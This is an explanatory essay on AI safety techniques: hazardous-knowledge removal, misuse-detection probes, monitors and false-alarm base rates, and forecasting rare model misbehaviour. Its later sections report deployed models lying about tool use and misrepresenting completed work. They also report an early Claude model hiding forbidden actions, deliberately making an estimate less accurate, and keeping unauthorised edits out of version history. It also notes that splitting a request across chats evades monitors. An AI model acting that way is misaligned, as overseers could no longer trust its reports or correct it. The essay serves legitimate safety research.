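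Hacking falls somewhere in between. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It removed the material from both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites Reuters. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

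The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than its predecessor. A likely reason is that exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. A model that programs well can discover a rare fact about a program by examining it, but can't discover a laboratory result just by thinking. Removing rare facts should therefore work best when a model has no other way to get them.

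### Removing facts through dictionary features

Researchers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models that have already learned it. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried this with SAE features in two small Gemma models. They looked for features that fire often on text about hazardous biology and rarely on text about other biology. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a negative value.

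Changing a single feature could make a model fail some of the WMDP-Bio questions, with little effect outside biology. Covering several topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changed the features only when a condition was met, and reports that this preserved more harmless knowledge than either earlier method.

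The side effects make sense if these features represent topics rather than single facts. Suppressing a feature for a family of viruses would affect answers about vaccines as well as weapons. If each fact had its own feature, a researcher could in principle remove one fact without affecting related ones.

Setting the features to zero did not work, and a hypothetical example shows one possible reason. Suppose the model recalls a fact when the total evidence for its topic is above 3, and the evidence is 6, of which the chosen feature contributes 2. Setting the feature to zero leaves 4, so the model still recalls the fact. Setting it to −5 reduces the total to −1, so the model fails to recall it. If something like this happens in Gemma, the feature did not contain the fact, and the negative value disrupted the model's processing of the whole topic.

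This kind of disruption doesn't require a dictionary. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected Zephyr-7B's activations away from the representations of hazardous cybersecurity text while the model was running. The model's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method needs examples of the hazardous subject but no list of individual facts. A low score after such an intervention doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the weights are unchanged and anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention.

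### Does a monitor need a feature for each fact?

Detecting misuse is easier than removing knowledge, because a person who wants help with an attack usually has to describe it. A monitor can therefore detect a request for help with a weapon from its theme, even if neither the monitor nor any dictionary represents the answer.

Developers have begun to build probes for this purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. The probes take far less compute than running a second language model on every conversation, because they use activations that Gemini computes anyway.

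The difficulty in this case is that the topic is too common. Requests for help with an attack closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. A probe that fired whenever the topic was hacking would constantly flag security staff, so a useful probe has to detect what the user is trying to do, which is a subtler signal. The probes are also fragile when real conversations differ from their training examples. Neither problem has much to do with rare facts, and a dictionary with a feature for every software flaw would solve neither.

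Another approach is to monitor the answer as well as the request. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a probe that gives every token a harm score as the model writes, so that a developer can intervene before the answer is complete. This helps when a conversation starts innocently and the model only later starts giving harmful help. The paper emphasises that a monitor must catch most harmful content with very few false alarms, because a service that blocks too many conversations is unusable.

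### When the theme is absent

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what time the guards at an office building change shifts, because they want to bring a cake that both teams can share. The answer might also be the one fact a burglar is still missing. Similarly, the answer to a technical question about an ordinary industrial process could help someone make a weapon if the two processes share a difficult step.

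Whether a monitor can detect a request for a hazardous detail depends on what the model represents while it answers. A model that has learned about the detail's dangerous use may represent that use in the activations of its answer, even if the user never mentioned it. A probe run on every token might then detect it, but a probe run only on the request would probably miss it.

If the model does not connect a dangerous fact to the theme, a probe for the theme will not detect it. This is the one case where a feature for the particular fact looks valuable, but a researcher would have to know that the fact was dangerous before looking for its feature. They could then also write a few hundred examples and train a probe, or have a second model check answers for the fact. The main obstacle is listing the dangerous facts rather than the rarity of their features, and a larger dictionary would not make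 listing them much easier.

A user can make detection even harder by asking for different parts of a plan in separate chats. The activations in each chat then reflect one harmless question, so a monitor would have to compare chats to detect the plan.

Filtering such facts out of the training data is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious request. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it, however innocent the question, unless it finds the fact with a search tool. But a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* finds documents by technical vocabulary. If a dangerous detail appears in a manual about an ordinary industrial process, the filter may miss the document because its wording looks ordinary, which is also why a monitor misses the question.

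Researchers could test the monitors by rewriting questions with known hazardous answers until the theme disappears. If a probe still responded to the answers, the model must be making the connection itself. If the probe stopped responding, they could check whether one trained on the particular facts did better.

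## Can a rare concept or a rare event still be detected?

Rarity makes a concept hard for an SAE to discover without labels, but for a probe it mainly makes examples harder to collect. Suppose a concept occurs once in ten million tokens. A billion tokens of training text then contain it about 100 times, which is 0.00001% of the tokens over which the SAE's error is averaged. Training reduces that error more by using the SAE's features for other concepts. If a researcher finds the same 100 tokens and adds 100 similar ones without the concept, half of the probe's training examples are positive, and the probe is trained only to tell the two groups apart.

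To train a probe, researchers still need to know the concept and have true examples of it. The lie detectors that failed on new kinds of lie may have lacked such examples. In a 2025 forum discussion of SAE research, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks described cases where it may be very hard to collect data that isolates the concept. For example, a model might tell users what they already believe instead of what it has worked out itself. Both behaviors produce the same answer whenever the user is right, and no one can label the examples if the right answer is unknown. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases like this, and only about 35% from finding problems that nobody anticipated. Another commenter questioned whether such cases would arise in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating data.

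Researchers can also look for unanticipated problems in a model's behaviour instead of its activations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. If a user writes "you never ran that search", the complaint identifies the failure even if no researcher had anticipated it. The failure has already happened at least once by then, but researchers can use the example to build a probe.

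### Specialised sparse autoencoders

In 2024, Muhamed and colleagues tried to make rare concepts common in an SAE's training text without having to label the concepts. They trained an ordinary SAE further on text about one subject and called the result a *specialised sparse autoencoder*. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a general web collection for similar text until they had 13.9 million tokens.

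Each SAE was judged by how well the language model still predicted text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. On physics papers, the specialised SAEs did better than one trained further on the whole web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, particularly when the test text was physics questions and instructions rather than papers. The specialised SAE also had features for a larger share of the rare words in physics papers. Results on toxic language were similar.

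Even within one subject, an SAE still learns common concepts first. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with a *tilted* loss:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$, and the tilt $t$ controls how much weight the highest losses get. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, and each example has a quarter of the influence on training. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 3.67, and the badly reconstructed example has about 95% of the influence. As $t$ grows, the tilted loss approaches 5, the largest of the four losses.

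In a small test on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare words and slightly raised the average error. On physics and toxic text, tilting further increased the share of rare words that had features. The features also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues consider better for detecting a concept but worse for precise control. An SAE may also reconstruct a passage badly because the text is garbled, so a tilted loss could devote features to noise.

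Specialised SAEs also helped repair a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender. Removing gender features from the classifier gave 76.0% accuracy on its least accurately classified group with ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After retraining, the accuracies were much closer, at 89.0% and 89.5%. Marks later noted that deleting gendered words also does well on this task, so it may not need an SAE.

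Muhamed and colleagues give detecting deception as a motive, but they didn't test it, and it isn't obvious how they could have with this method. A web search that starts from examples of deception will mostly find text about liars, which is common anyway. A model's own deception occurs in its transcripts, so researchers would need confirmed examples from those transcripts, which they also lack for training probes.

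The Safe-SAIL team has since trained dictionaries on safety-related text, though its catalogue also omits deceptive alignment. Google DeepMind tested more directly whether specialising a dictionary helps detection.

### Dictionary features against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also rewrote some harmful requests to be harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that were not in the training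 set.

A plain linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No single dictionary feature could properly separate even the training examples. A classifier built from about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the new data. Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier built from a few features to do better than the probe on new data, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details.

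Further training the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to those chats, sometimes repeated several times, brought no clear improvement. It should have helped if the only problem was that harmful intent was too rare in the SAEs' training text, but the extra training was short and the results were noisy.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored only about 0.04–0.05 below the plain probe on the new data. So most of the information was still in the reconstructions, but spread over many features. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE failed to learn.

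The dictionary did help reveal an accidental difference between the two original datasets. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the plain probe's excellent score depends partly on the dictionary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues made the same comparison on many more datasets. They chose difficult conditions where dictionary features might have an advantage, including few examples, wrong labels and very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

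Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and test data that resemble the training data, which may underestimate how well dictionary features work in real use. This objection applies less to the DeepMind test, which changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks between training and testing. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a plain probe on these tasks, because classifiers that use few concepts may not generalise better. If so, the comparisons are a good reason to use a plain probe for a known concept with good examples, but they provide little evidence of how well dictionaries find unknown concepts.

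### How often do deployed models misbehave?

A model may represent deception very clearly even if it deceives someone in only one of a million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 graded the responses, and for deceptive behaviour it could also read GPT-5.4's written reasoning.

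Per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 322 times, misrepresented what work it had completed 259 times, lied about its use of tools 207 times, and falsely claimed to be working in the background about 8 times. Lying about tools was therefore not very rare, and it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2. The figures exclude business accounts, coding agents and users who don't share their data. They also count all false statements that fit a category's description, whether or not they were deliberate attempts to mislead.

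More serious deception seems to be much rarer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), early versions of the model took forbidden actions and tried to hide them in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. In one case, the model got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the version history.

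Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The concepts were well represented even though the events were extremely rare. But Anthropic was examining episodes it had already found. To use the same features as an alarm, it would also need to know how often they fire in harmless sessions, such as when a programmer asks how to hide passwords in a log file.

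### Why most alarms can be false

If one response in 100,000 is bad, a million responses contain about 10 bad ones. A detector that catches 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones would catch nearly all of those 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 good responses, so fewer than 1% of the responses it flags would be bad.

If $p$ is the share of bad responses, $h$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, then

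$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

The formula doesn't include how often the concept occurs in text or how active its feature is. A clearer representation can help only by raising $h$ or lowering $f$, and raising $h$ helps very little here. Catching every bad response would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. If scores for good and bad responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.9996, which is close to perfect.

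The same detector would perform very differently on the behaviours that OpenAI and Anthropic measured:

| Behaviour | Cases per million | Cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 2,068 | 1,965 | 998 | 66% |
| Claiming background work | 83 | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |
| The example above | 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Cover-ups while coding, at one in a million | 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

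(The last row counts transcripts and the others count responses.)

A concept that is common in text can raise $f$, because a detector that responds to the topic will also flag crime stories and questions about fraud.

At least half the alarms in the example would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about one good response in 100,000. A stricter threshold lowers false alarms but misses more bad responses. When Cundy and Gleave set their lie detector to flag almost no honest answers, it still caught about 35% of the lies. If a model lied ten times, a detector with an independent 35% chance of catching each lie would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. Such a detector can show that a model tends to lie, but it isn't reliable enough to stop a single disastrous act.

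Another solution is to send the alarms to a slower, more careful check. If that check keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 9 real and 10 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a convincing piece of fiction might cause a false alarm in both.

OpenAI similarly has a model review each session of its internal coding agents and send suspicious ones to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, in tens of millions of sessions. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, which is few enough for people to check, but it doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

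False alarms also affect the measured rates of misbehaviour. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.01% of responses would produce 10 false flags per 100,000, more than the 8 flags that Williams and colleagues found for claims of background work. Their grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of responses for this behaviour, but some of the 8 could still be mistakes.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

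Before release, a developer has to estimate the rates of events that may never have occurred in testing. If none of 10,000 independent responses is bad, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or about 300 bad responses per million.

The most direct method is to simulate ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, they made their final forecasts before looking at the real rates. They predicted 198 lies about tools per 100,000 responses, close to the actual 207 and far from the previous model's 65. But they predicted only 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They attribute their largest errors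 mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In GPT-5.4's system card, OpenAI published an earlier forecast that 99.9534% of responses would not violate its harassment policy. That implies about 47 violations per 100,000, and Williams and colleagues later measured 63.

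A simulation can detect a behaviour only if it includes enough conversations for the behaviour to occur. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the rates of rare harmful responses by making those responses more likely. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless, so the 74% figure is reliable only if the judge is very accurate. The same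 judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, which suggests that its error rate is lower than one in 10,000, although the rate could differ between models.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations against the direction for refusal, which produces a less safe version. They sample responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from this version and correct for the steering:

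$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of the response under the original and the steered model, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the steered model does so half the time. If every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under steering, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000 in the average. In 500 samples from the steered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

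Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Refusal, a common and well-represented concept, helped them measure a rare event. But they found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

The steered model must also produce the kinds of bad response that the original would. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model, using a billion responses and simple behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese. The behaviours occurred in between one response in 10 and one in 100,000. Prompts and steering made them more common with little compute, but the resulting responses differed greatly from the model's own rare ones. Training on real examples worked better, but only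 after about a million runs of the model, because the researchers first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling. Steering's failure depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. When a steered model seldom produces the original's kinds of bad response, a small sample will usually underestimate the risk.

Some requests are much more dangerous than others, and a test with a few hundred requests will probably miss the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst request will be in a much larger set. They measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they find that approximately

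$$-\log Q(n) = C n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous test requests. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ for one request in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The logarithm has halved, so the formula predicts $10^{-2}$ for one in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. A behaviour that looked practically impossible in the small test would then be likely to appear in wide use.

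Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They also assume that real requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold when a model gains new abilities or people start using it differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a model for long-running tasks. Existing tests had missed these failures, which appeared only during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access.
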